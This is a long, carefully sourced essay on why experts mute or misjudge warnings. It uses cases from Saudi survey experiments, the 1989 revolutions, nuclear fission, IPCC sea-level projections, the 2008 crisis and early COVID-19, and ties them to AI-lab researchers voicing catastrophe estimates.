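If people act against their own views because they misjudge everyone else's, correcting the mistake should change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of 30 from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29.

In an anonymous survey, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid them for correctly guessing how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. So most of the men supported this but underestimated how many others did, even among their neighbors.

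Half of the men then learned the true number for their session. At the end, every man could choose either an online gift card or a registration for his wife with a job-matching service. Among men who had not learned the number, 23 percent chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. All of the increase came from men who had guessed too low, among whom learning the number raised the share from 21 percent to about 33 percent.

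Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. Those who had learned the true number were more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (about 16 percent, against 6 percent of the others) and had interviewed for one (about 6 percent against 1 percent). The study was too small to show whether more wives had found jobs.

These later results depend on what husbands told an interviewer, but Bursztyn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Saudi survey firm recorded which jobs women chose and whether they turned up. The firm offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in malls for 20 percent more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey had supported women working outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18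 percent chose the malls, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those who were. About 26 percent of the women who were told turned up for the mall job, compared with 15 percent of the others.

In the national survey of about 1,500 men, support for women working was almost the same, at 80 percent, when the format concealed each man's individual answer. This suggests the men weren't just telling the researchers what sounded modern. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate this support. But it found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family, so people may not make the same mistake on every question about working women.

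It is less clear that the men had been hiding their views. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who seldom discussed it had much larger misperceptions than those who often did. They may have avoided the subject because they expected disapproval, or it may just not have come up. Either way, they wouldn't have learned what their friends thought.

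The same experiment at an AI lab would be harder to interpret. Bursztyn and colleagues think the information worked mainly by making women's work seem more acceptable, and the effect was the same size among men who already approved of it. If Ruth learned that most of her colleagues also put the chance of catastrophe near 20 percent, she might feel safer saying so. But she might also become more confident in the number, because her colleagues know things about AI that she does not. Either could change what she said afterward.

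### Eastern Europe in 1989

Communist governments had ruled much of Eastern Europe for four decades when most of them lost power within a few months. *Now out of Never* attributes the speed of the collapse to East Europeans who despised their governments but kept quiet, which misled everyone, themselves included, about whether an uprising could succeed. Governments also restricted information about public opinion. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin of poll results carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends."

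Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union then made protest look less dangerous. Poland's communists lost badly in partly free elections in June 1989. In Leipzig, East Germany, weekly demonstrations grew from several thousand people in September to around 70,000 on October 9, when the security forces held back. More people joined each week after that, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9. Success in one country encouraged protesters in the next, and the government of Czechoslovakia gave way within weeks. Kuran suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the army.

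Kuran's account is persuasive, but it is much easier to give after the fact than before. If a government falls, we can say that people's thresholds for joining the opposition were low enough for a cascade, and if it survives, we can say that a gap in the thresholds must have prevented one. Nobody measured the thresholds beforehand. Kuran himself remarks that once a revolution has exposed a society's conflicts, almost any writer with some imagination can explain it with almost any theory, and this complaint applies to his own theory too.

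Asking people after a revolution what they used to believe doesn't settle the matter, because they have reasons to misremember. It is safer to claim an early loss of faith in the old regime, so people who joined late describe themselves as longtime opponents. Twenty years after the revolutions of 1989, an eyewitness to the crowds reviewed books on the subject in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that historians had learned a good deal about high politics but "little new" about what had moved the crowds.

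Explanations of this kind, like most explanations of social events, assume something about what people were thinking. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argues in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004) that if people in a revolution are mostly confused, understanding their experience may count against all such explanations. A protester who didn't know on Sunday what she would do on Monday may not have had a fixed threshold.

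Kuran replies that his theory predicts the surprise. If people hide their preferences, neither observers nor participants can know how close a society is to a revolution. He therefore expected revolutions to keep surprising the world, and defended this claim in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). In the same journal issue, the sociologist Randall Collins disagreed, citing his own prediction of the Soviet collapse as evidence that people can foresee such events with a good theory and accurate data.

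Kuran compared his work to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. The comparison is fair, since a doctor can identify what makes a heart attack likely without being able to predict when it will happen. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* argued that such uprisings could happen without warning wherever repression keeps people from openly stating their political preferences.

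If people hide beliefs they think are unpopular, sudden reversals such as revolutions should be more common where it is risky to speak. An observer could check this by comparing those countries with ones where it is safe. This prediction is more useful than saying that some future revolution will be a surprise, which is easy to get right and which other theories would also predict. To say which country is close to a reversal, someone would have to find out what its people say when no one can identify them.

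## Scientific caution: nuclear fission and sea-level rise

The rule against speaking up without solid data is especially strong in science. Scientific reticence is the habit of understating an alarming finding until the evidence is too strong for colleagues to fault. The climate scientist James Hansen complained of it in 2007, arguing that his colleagues were more worried about rising seas than they would say in public. Physicists had a similar argument in 1939, when a few of them realized that uranium might be used to make a bomb.

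Scientists can be cautious without softening what they believe. A glaciologist who doubts an alarming result until a second team confirms it, and says so, is reporting her belief accurately. She would be softening her view only if she thought the result was probably right and played it down because of how people would react.

### What a false alarm costs

Scientific convention guards mainly against false alarms, which are warnings of things that don't happen, rather than misses, which are failures to warn of things that do. Statisticians call these Type 1 and Type 2 errors. In many fields, researchers claim to have found an effect only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5 percent of the time. This keeps false alarms rare, but it also causes researchers to miss some real effects.

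A scientist's interests can differ from the public's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would lose 10 points of reputation for a false alarm but only 1 for a miss, because her colleagues missed it too. If she thinks a disaster has probability p, she loses 10(1 − p) points on average by warning and p by staying silent, so she does better to warn only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the public loses 1 point from a needless precaution and 100 from an unexpected disaster, it is better off with a warning whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. Ruth's 20 percent lies between these two thresholds. The gap would be narrower if the precaution were expensive, like evacuating a city.

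In principle, she could avoid the problem by stating her probability, which would not be wrong just because nothing happened. But people may treat even a hedged warning as a false alarm, as NASA found in 1992. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, recount that NASA scientists measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and warned that a major ozone hole could develop that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another federal agency spoke of "Chicken Little research." A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell." The criticism evidently made NASA more cautious, whether or not false alarms actually reduce public trust in scientists. An Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011,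 after an unusually long cold spell in the stratosphere.

### Fermi's ten percent

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized that if an atom released two neutrons when one neutron split it, those two could split two more atoms, and so on in a chain reaction that could set off an explosion. In January 1939 he learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether uranium gave off neutrons when it split, but Szilard wanted physicists to keep any such discovery from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there.

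Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium would emit neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

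Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but meant different things by it. Fermi wanted to avoid asserting too much, so he played down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to limit the risk by assuming that one would happen and taking every precaution.

Nobody in Szilard's story disputes the 10 percent. A 10 percent chance is much too low for a physicist to announce a discovery, but it is high enough to justify precautions if the discovery could give Hitler a bomb. Two people who agree on a probability can still disagree about what to do, and one may sound much calmer than the other.

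Fermi's phrase was vague, much like the CIA's "serious possibility," but he gave a number as soon as Rabi asked for one. He doesn't seem to have hidden the possibility from the public either. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, mentions a news release of February 24, 1939, that quoted Fermi as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. Fermi's case therefore does not meet the test for softening. We have some evidence of his private belief from Szilard, who was recalling it about two decades later and who supplied the words "play down." But we have no public statement that was clearly milder than that belief, and no sign that Fermi adjusted what he said to suit an audience.

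### Joliot's decision to publish

Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. On March 3, he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group found them too. The Columbia physicists estimated that each split atom released about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to a journal on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and arranged a delay.

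By then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had published its own discovery of the neutrons. Szilard had written to Joliot on February 2 to warn him about bombs and to say he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other things and didn't mention secrecy. Weart thinks this must have strengthened Joliot's impression that Szilard was acting alone. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea.

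At the end of March a friend of Szilard's finally cabled the French team to propose a joint delay. They replied that the idea was "very reasonable but comes too late," because an American news service had already reported similar work. That report concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron emission. The team had other reasons to publish. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and the team doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact. They might also need credit for their discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. They expected private copies of any paper to reach Germany anyway, and they thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one. Weart says they were right about the bombs that physicists then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.

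On April 22 Joliot's French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect, and German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility. Joliot's decision to publish therefore seems to have helped start Germany's nuclear research. It may have been a bad decision, but it was not softening, since he made a dangerous fact more widely known.

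Szilard was the most alarmed of the physicists and also the keenest to keep results out of print. He wanted to withhold the evidence from Germany while warning friendly governments about the danger. That summer he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* quotes his view that what most scientists really fear is "to make a fool of themselves." He thought Einstein did not have this fear.

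Secrecy about the evidence proved valuable the next year. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he kept it secret at his department's request. German scientists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon.

### Hansen and the ice sheets

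In the sea-level case, Hansen, a NASA scientist who had been warning about climate change since the early 1980s, did accuse other scientists of believing more than they said. When carmakers sued California over its emissions rules, he testified that the sea would probably rise more than a meter this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), Hansen admits that he couldn't think of one on the spot, though he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with experts on ice.

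Hansen blames this caution on what he calls the John Mercer effect. In 1978 Mercer, a glaciologist, suggested that burning fossil fuels could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise the sea by several meters. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer. He also believed scientists who played down the dangers found it easier to get funding. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. The department also criticized the paper on scientific grounds, so it may have reversed the decision because it thought the work was poor.

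Hansen's best evidence comes from a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he had told Congress that human-caused warming had begun. Participants told the reporter Richard Kerr that if there were a secret ballot, most people there would say greenhouse warming was probably under way. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things "that we are reluctant to say ourselves." This looks like the gap between private and public views that Kuran described. But the participants were guessing how others would vote, and they were asked about whether warming had started, not how fast ice sheets would break up. Hansen concedes that he couldn't see how to prove his colleagues were reticent about ice sheets.

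Hansen's colleagues could also have been very worried about ice without sharing his numbers. As an illustration, he supposed that ice sheets would raise the sea by 1 centimeter between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. The total by 2095 would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimeters, or about 5 meters. Half of this would come in the last decade and only 3 centimeters by 2025, so the first 20 years of observations could hardly confirm or refute the doubling. He acknowledged that he could not prove the doubling time was right.

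### The 2007 report on sea level

Hansen wrote his paper shortly after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, released a summary of its fourth report. A table in the summary gave a projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. According to the table's heading, this range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow."

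Ice sheets lose ice by melting at the surface, but they can also slide into the ocean faster, for instance when the floating shelves that hold them back break up. Satellites had recently shown parts of Greenland and West Antarctica speeding up in ways that existing models did not predict. In a post for RealClimate (2007), Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist who attended the meeting that approved the summary, explained how it accounted for this. The warmest scenario included about 28 centimeters from the expansion of warming water and 12 from mountain glaciers. Snowfall on the ice sheets was expected to outweigh surface melting, which lowered the total by 3 centimeters. Faster ice flow added 3, on the assumption that the recent rate would stay the same all century. That makes 40 centimeters, with no net contribution from the two ice sheets.

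The IPCC disclosed the omission in the summary's text, which said that if ice flow increased along with temperature, it could add another 10 to 20 centimeters, and that larger values were possible. The full IPCC *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) added that the models could not fully explain the rise since 1961 and that its projections might therefore be too low. But many newspapers printed only the range. Some reported that the IPCC had cut its worst case from 88 centimeters to 59, although the old figure included some uncertainty about ice flow and the new one did not.

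The German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, had proposed taking ice flow out of the table and discussing it only in the text. This would have lowered the numbers slightly but made clear what they covered. Nobody supported the idea. One reason the report's authors gave against it was that they couldn't recalculate the figures quickly enough, which doesn't sound like an attempt to calm the public.

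O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved in the report and examined its documents to learn why it gave no figure for West Antarctica. They concluded that new observations had made the report's authors less certain, and that the way the IPCC chose and organized its writing teams had made it harder to agree on a range. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to extracts reproduced in Judith Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticized the IPCC, saw no misconduct. She thought the previous report had been overconfident, and that the new one should have explained what had changed and included the full range of plausible outcomes.

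Richard Alley, one of the report's authors, gave a simpler explanation. He told Kerr that many people had wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, but "we dug our heels in" because he and his coauthors didn't know enough to give an answer. If they believed that, they were not softening. They 
had considered describing 59 centimeters as a probable lower limit for the warmest scenario, and doing so might still have served readers better.

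### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues suspected a wider pattern. Because climate skeptics often accuse scientists of exaggerating, the researchers gathered studies that compared past projections with what happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice shrank much faster in summer than the models had simulated. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Temperatures rose about as much as expected, and the IPCC's statements on hurricanes were close to those of another expert panel.

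Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama." In their view, scientists prize restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. Critics outside science also encourage this caution, but Brysse and colleagues don't think outside pressure fully explains it. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or party had a stake in the answer. One paleontologist wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever theory fitted the data with "minimum astonishment."

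The dinosaur example makes softening look less likely. Those geologists demanded strong evidence before accepting the meteorite explanation, and as far as anyone knows, they were not secretly convinced of it. A climate scientist with the same habit would sincerely expect too little warming or melting, so an anonymous survey would reveal no hidden view. Brysse and colleagues' theory includes both this sincere bias and the fear of criticism, and we can't tell which one produced a projection just because it turns out too low.

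It is also unclear how strong the pattern is. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, made projections that were too high for both temperature and sea level. Brysse and colleagues also relied on a few studies, some of which used much of the same data. Rahmstorf, who had pressed the IPCC to say more about the risk, led one of these studies. The records were also short, and a decade or so of unusually fast or slow change can make a sound projection look wrong.

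The IPCC's projections look better over a longer period. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison by two of the university's researchers. In 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimeters over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9. But it underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, and the total came out nearly right partly because other contributions were smaller than projected. So the IPCC was close on the total, which is the number most people would check, but too cautious in projecting the ice loss that worried Hansen.

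Other evidence is mixed. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that regional projections agreed with observations across 96 percent of the ocean's area and tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water, including melted ice. Reviewers at Science Feedback, a site that checks press coverage of science, objected to a New York Times op-ed claiming that scientists had badly underestimated climate change. One of them, Alexis Berg of Harvard, wrote that climate scientists had been making broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

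The IPCC has since become more willing to discuss extreme outcomes. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100 if emissions were very high, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarizes a paper warning that governments may have to plan for at least 1 meter this century. Hansen's claim in court was therefore less eccentric than the lawyer made it sound, although 5 meters is still far outside the usual projections. Evidence from the distant past supports him on how much ice could eventually melt, though it doesn't show how much of the rise to expect by 2100. According to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025), the sea was probably several meters higher about 125,000 years ago, when the planet was only 0.5 to 1.5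 degrees Celsius warmer than before industrialization.

### Did the climate scientists soften their beliefs?

To show that the scientists softened what they published, a critic needs evidence of what they privately believed, and there is little of it. Hansen had impressions from conversations and emails. Brysse and colleagues interviewed Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, who said that for many of the scenarios in recent IPCC predictions, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report." This is the most direct testimony that scientists expected worse outcomes than they published, but Shanklin was speaking about scientists in general, and the quoted part of the interview contains no figures. Nobody has found private estimates from these scientists like those later revealed in oil companies' internal documents.

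The IPCC's message was milder than it could have been, because the table left out a danger that the text described, and readers predictably remembered the table. But the message should be compared with what the authors believed, and several of them told interviewers that they had made the best judgment they could with the information available.

Comments by Shanklin and Neil Harris suggest that some scientists softened what they wrote. Shanklin said that scientific assessments follow a "crying wolf principle," because people stop believing anyone who raises the alarm too often. Harris, who contributed to two earlier IPCC reports, thought that each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He said that industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made later authors more cautious. These comments don't show that such caution is why the 2007 report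 left out rapid ice loss, and there was an adequate scientific reason for leaving it out.

A group's report can also be milder than some of its members' beliefs without anyone softening their views. Suppose five glaciologists must agree on the highest sea-level rise that a planner should prepare for. Three think it is 60 centimeters, one thinks 1 meter, and one thinks 2 meters. They all tell each other what they believe, then sign a report that gives 60 centimeters, the only figure a majority will accept. A planner who reads it will build the same sea wall as if the two with higher estimates had kept quiet.

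## Muted warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic

From 1990 to 2004, the Yale economist Robert Shiller sat on a panel that advised the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, he wrote in The New York Times that he had warned about bubbles in stocks and housing while on the panel, but "very gently." He felt vulnerable expressing such "quirky views," because people who stray too far from a group's consensus may lose their place in it.

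Shiller admitted both what he had privately believed and why he had muted it. But he did so after the crash had proved the people who worried right, and forecasters tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

### What Shiller wrote before the crash

For *Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market?*, Case and Shiller (2003) surveyed recent homebuyers in four American cities. In Los Angeles, San Francisco and Boston, buyers expected prices to rise by an average of 13 to 15 percent a year for the next ten years. At 14 percent a year, a $400,000 house would cost almost $1.5 million after ten years. A few extreme answers raised these averages, but the typical buyer was also optimistic.

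Case and Shiller saw signs of a bubble in some cities and expected prices to fall in a few of them. They found that rising incomes alone explained nearly all of the increase in house prices in more than 40 states. They concluded that a nationwide drop in real housing prices was "unlikely," and that cities would probably decline at different times, which would limit the damage to the economy. Prices fell across most of the country at the same time, and the national index named after the two men lost more than a quarter of its value between 2006 and 2012.

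If the paper gives Shiller's real opinion, he had no forecast of a national crash to withhold from the panel in 2003. He could have muted his worry about certain cities, but he was publishing that worry under his own name. He may have softened the paper too, or deferred to his coauthor, but the simpler explanation is that he was less alarmed in 2003 than he later remembered. The economist Christopher Mayer, whose comments appeared with the paper, thought even then that it slightly understated the risk, noting that prices had fallen before in the states where Case and Shiller didn't expect large declines. He also said that many economists saw little evidence of a bubble, so Shiller's views probably did sound quirky to the panel.

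By June 2005 Shiller was blunt. *Bubble, Bubble, Where's the Housing Bubble?* quotes his warning that the bubble "probably will end ugly" and reports that he suggested real prices might fall by half within a decade. He had left the panel the year before, which fits his claim that membership had restrained him. But house prices had also risen a great deal since 2003, so even an economist with no panel to please might have become more alarmed.

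Shiller does mention a fear of seeming alarmist in the 2008 essay, but in connection with the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, not the panel. There he warned that falling prices could bankrupt financial institutions and cause a worldwide recession. He published the warning even though he expected people to accuse him of alarmism.

In Yale Alumni Magazine's *They called him "Mr. Bubble"*, the New York Times columnist David Leonhardt recalls that Robert Toll, who ran a large home-building company, brought up Shiller unprompted and said, "He's selling himself." People now make the same charge against AI insiders who warn of catastrophe. Leonhardt had advised readers to consider renting until prices came down, but even he had trouble going as far as Shiller did.

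Shiller suspects that others kept quieter than he did. In PBS NewsHour's *Nobel Laureate Bob Shiller on Why the Fed Can't Say There's a* (2013), he says that in 2005 he searched the Federal Reserve Board's website for research on a housing bubble and found one paper that raised the possibility. He phoned the economist who wrote it and asked why he hadn't said so more strongly. The economist "hemmed and hawed," and Shiller concluded that he was keeping his doubts to himself because people would attribute them to his superiors. That is plausible, but the economist did not say so, and he may have had only mild doubts and not known how to tell a famous professor that.

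### What the IMF said in confidence

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is supposed to warn its member countries about economic dangers, but it gave few clear warnings before 2008. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, examines why. The evaluators focused on 2004 to 2007, reading internal and public documents and interviewing staff, board members, government officials and outside economists. They asked whether the IMF had noticed the risks that led to the crisis, not whether it had predicted the crisis, which they thought nobody could fairly expect.

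The investigators accepted a finding when independent sources agreed on it, and discarded unusual views unless they found further evidence for them. This rule protects an inquiry against people with grudges, but it is slightly awkward when the inquiry is about why an organization ignored its dissenters, because it can exclude dissenting views too.

The evaluators compared what the IMF told the public with what its staff told the executive board in confidence, and the two largely matched. In March 2007, staff told the board that the recent turbulence in financial markets did not call for a fundamental reassessment of the outlook. In July, weeks before credit markets seized up, they raised their growth forecast. If the staff had been hiding their fears from the public, we might expect the confidential briefings to be gloomier. But the board represents the governments that own the IMF, so a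 nervous economist had reasons to be careful there too, and conversations among staff would be better evidence of what they believed.

IMF staff described pressure to conform. Several senior people said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career." Others felt they could not speak frankly about the policies of the largest member countries, because "you're owned by these governments." Officials in some large economies pressed the IMF to tone down its criticism. American officials apparently did not, although the crisis began in the United States, where a warning mattered most.

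Surveys of IMF staff suggest that economists felt pressure to conform, but they don't measure silence about the crisis. In October 2009 an IMF regional department surveyed its own staff. Just under half of its economists agreed that their ideas and opinions were "considered and listened to," and one respondent complained that the department had "no courage to take on countries, especially G7." A separate survey, described in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Survey Evidence*, went to 1,279 IMF economists. A majority of those who answered said their research frequently had to be aligned with the IMF's views. None of these questions covered whether anyone had expected a crisis and kept quiet, and economists who felt pressure to conform may have had no warning to suppress.

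The evaluators called self-censorship "a significant factor" but gave more weight to mistakes the staff shared. IMF economists believed that markets would discipline banks, that new financial products spread risk safely, and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. Their favorite models hardly included banks. The evaluators admitted that they ranked the causes by subjective judgment.

The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis. They meant a failure to question shared assumptions, which can be entirely sincere. That differs in an important way from censoring one's own doubts, which is what Shiller meant by the word when PBS NewsHour asked him about the Fed. In a formal reply, staff of the IMF (2011) reasonably complained that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation." They also noted that most financial experts outside the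 IMF had missed the crisis, which is hard to explain by fear of IMF managers.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Some people warned openly. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, told a conference of central bankers that new financial products might have made the world riskier. If confidence failed, he said, banks might stop lending to one another. The IMF put the speech on its website, and he repeated the argument elsewhere, but his warning had no effect on the IMF's work program or main publications. Most staff thought the danger was improbable, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, and some people blamed a turf war over who should lead on financial questions for this.

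Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the country's annual economic output in 2003 to almost ten times that size. In 2007 a member of the IMF's board said that Iceland was essentially operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. IMF staff wrote that year that the country's prospects "remain enviable." The country's three largest banks failed in October 2008.

Warnings about American housing were public even earlier. In 2002 *The Run-Up in Home Prices*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, argued that house prices had outpaced rents. It also pointed to a record share of empty rental homes, a sign of weak demand that could burst the housing bubble.

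Governments also found the IMF's warnings hard to use. Officials told the evaluators that the staff had identified many of the risks but presented them as a "laundry list," without indicating which were likely or urgent. Staff sometimes delivered sensitive warnings orally and in private, and some officials who received them could not remember them later. An adviser may have good reason to speak privately, since a public warning about a bank can start a run on it. But a spoken warning is easy to forget, and nobody can prove afterward how strong it was.

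In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked economists why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, gathered economists, bankers and officials to discuss her question, and Tim Besley and Peter Hennessy sent her an answer in July 2009. They wrote that many people had foreseen trouble, though not its timing or exact form, and mentioned warnings from the Bank of England. They blamed the disaster mainly on "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people," who had not understood the risks to the system as a whole.

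Like the IMF evaluators' report, the letter emphasizes shared error, but it discusses fear much less. It is weaker evidence because it summarizes a discussion and does not compare confidential documents with public ones. The participants may also have found it easier to admit that they lacked imagination than that they lacked courage. But Shiller's explanation was appealing too, because in late 2008 it was more flattering for an economist to have seen the danger and been too polite to say so than to have missed it.

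### The Red Dawn emails

In early 2020 a group of American doctors, disease modelers and government health officials exchanged worried emails about a new coronavirus in China. They called the email chain "Red Dawn," and The New York Times published parts of it that April. On January 28, when the United States had five confirmed cases, Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote, "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad." The same day Alex Azar, the health secretary, told reporters that the virus was potentially a very serious threat, but that Americans should not worry for their own safety at this point.

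Mecher and Azar were talking about different things. Mecher was describing what he expected in the following months, while Azar was describing the risk on January 28, when an American was very unlikely to catch the virus. Azar's reassurance was true that day, but it could still mislead people who took a low risk now to mean a low risk later. The emails don't show what Azar believed, so they don't establish that officials knew one thing and told the public another.

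Mecher's friends did speak up. Some of the people on the emails held senior positions, so he was making his case to the government from inside it. James Lawler, an infectious-disease doctor who also took part, told hospital leaders in February to prepare for some 480,000 American deaths. On the day Mecher wrote his email, The Wall Street Journal published an article by two former federal officials, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, urging the country to act. Expert warnings were public in January, but few people were listening.

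Other experts were sincerely calmer, at least on some questions. In a February 5 email, which journalists obtained in 2021, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease specialist, advised a former health secretary not to wear a mask on a trip. He later gave the public much the same advice. Many people came to believe that officials had played down masks to save them for hospitals. Officials were certainly aware of the shortage, but Fauci's private advice to an acquaintance suggests that he also doubted a mask would help her.

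President Trump publicly softened what he believed about the coronavirus. On February 7 he told the journalist Bob Woodward, who was recording the call, that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu. Later that month he compared it to the flu in public. On March 19 he told Woodward that he had "wanted to always play it down" to avoid a panic. Few cases of softening are this well documented, with the private belief, the milder public statement, and the reason for the difference all on record. Trump was no expert, however, and we can't infer from his remarks whether health officials were muting their own views.

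At least one official warned the public frankly. On February 25, 2020, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that disruption to everyday life might be severe. She said she had told her children the same thing at breakfast. Stock prices fell, and the Times later reported that Trump had called Health Secretary Alex Azar to complain that she was frightening people. The next day the president said that the risk to Americans remained very low. This reaction may have discouraged other officials from being equally frank.

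### Britain's scientific advisers

In April 2020 Reuters concluded that for more than two months the British government's scientific advisers had not clearly signaled their growing fears to the government or the public. Its report drew on documents and interviews with more than 20 scientists, officials and politicians. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who sat on several advisory committees, said it had been obvious from about mid-January that the outbreak was very serious. Yet the official risk level stayed at "moderate" until March 12, eleven days before Britain locked down.

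This is closer to Shiller's story than the Red Dawn emails are, because the people who described their private alarm were also giving the advice. One of them mentioned not wanting to panic people unnecessarily. But they were talking to Reuters in the middle of a disaster, when having been worried in January would reflect well on them. Warnings are also sometimes missing for mundane reasons. When one of the committees discussed the risk level on February 21, Edmunds was on a bad phone line, and he wrote afterward that he thought the risk should be "high."

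The advisers also held back policy options. Edmunds told Reuters that his team had not modeled a full lockdown, because nobody thought it would be politically acceptable and it did not seem to be on the agenda. Neil Ferguson, a modeler at Imperial College London, said later that European scientists had assumed they couldn't get away with copying China, until Italy did. These scientists were leaving out an option they guessed ministers would refuse, not hiding a forecast. Because ministers never got to consider that option, neither side would have found out if the guess was wrong.

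### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Before each disaster, some experts did not believe the danger was great, some believed it was but muted their warnings, and some warned openly and were ignored. These cases look alike from the outside because the public was unprepared in all of them, but a reform that helps with one can be useless for another.

Protecting experts from retaliation won't produce a warning if they sincerely expect no disaster. An anonymous poll of IMF staff in 2006 would probably have found that most of them were not worried. They needed better models and people who would challenge their assumptions. The evaluators therefore recommended bringing outside critics into the IMF's discussions and setting up a unit to study unlikely disasters. But the staff pointed out that the economists who did foresee the crisis had much the same training as everyone else, so the IMF could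 not have found them by looking for unusual backgrounds.

When experts mute a belief they hold, the information already exists, and someone has to make it safer or easier for them to share. An organization can protect dissenters, collect estimates anonymously, or just ask for a number, as Rabi did with Fermi. If the New York Fed had asked each member of Shiller's panel to write down the probability of a national fall in house prices, he might have been braver than he was aloud, and we would know how much he was holding back.

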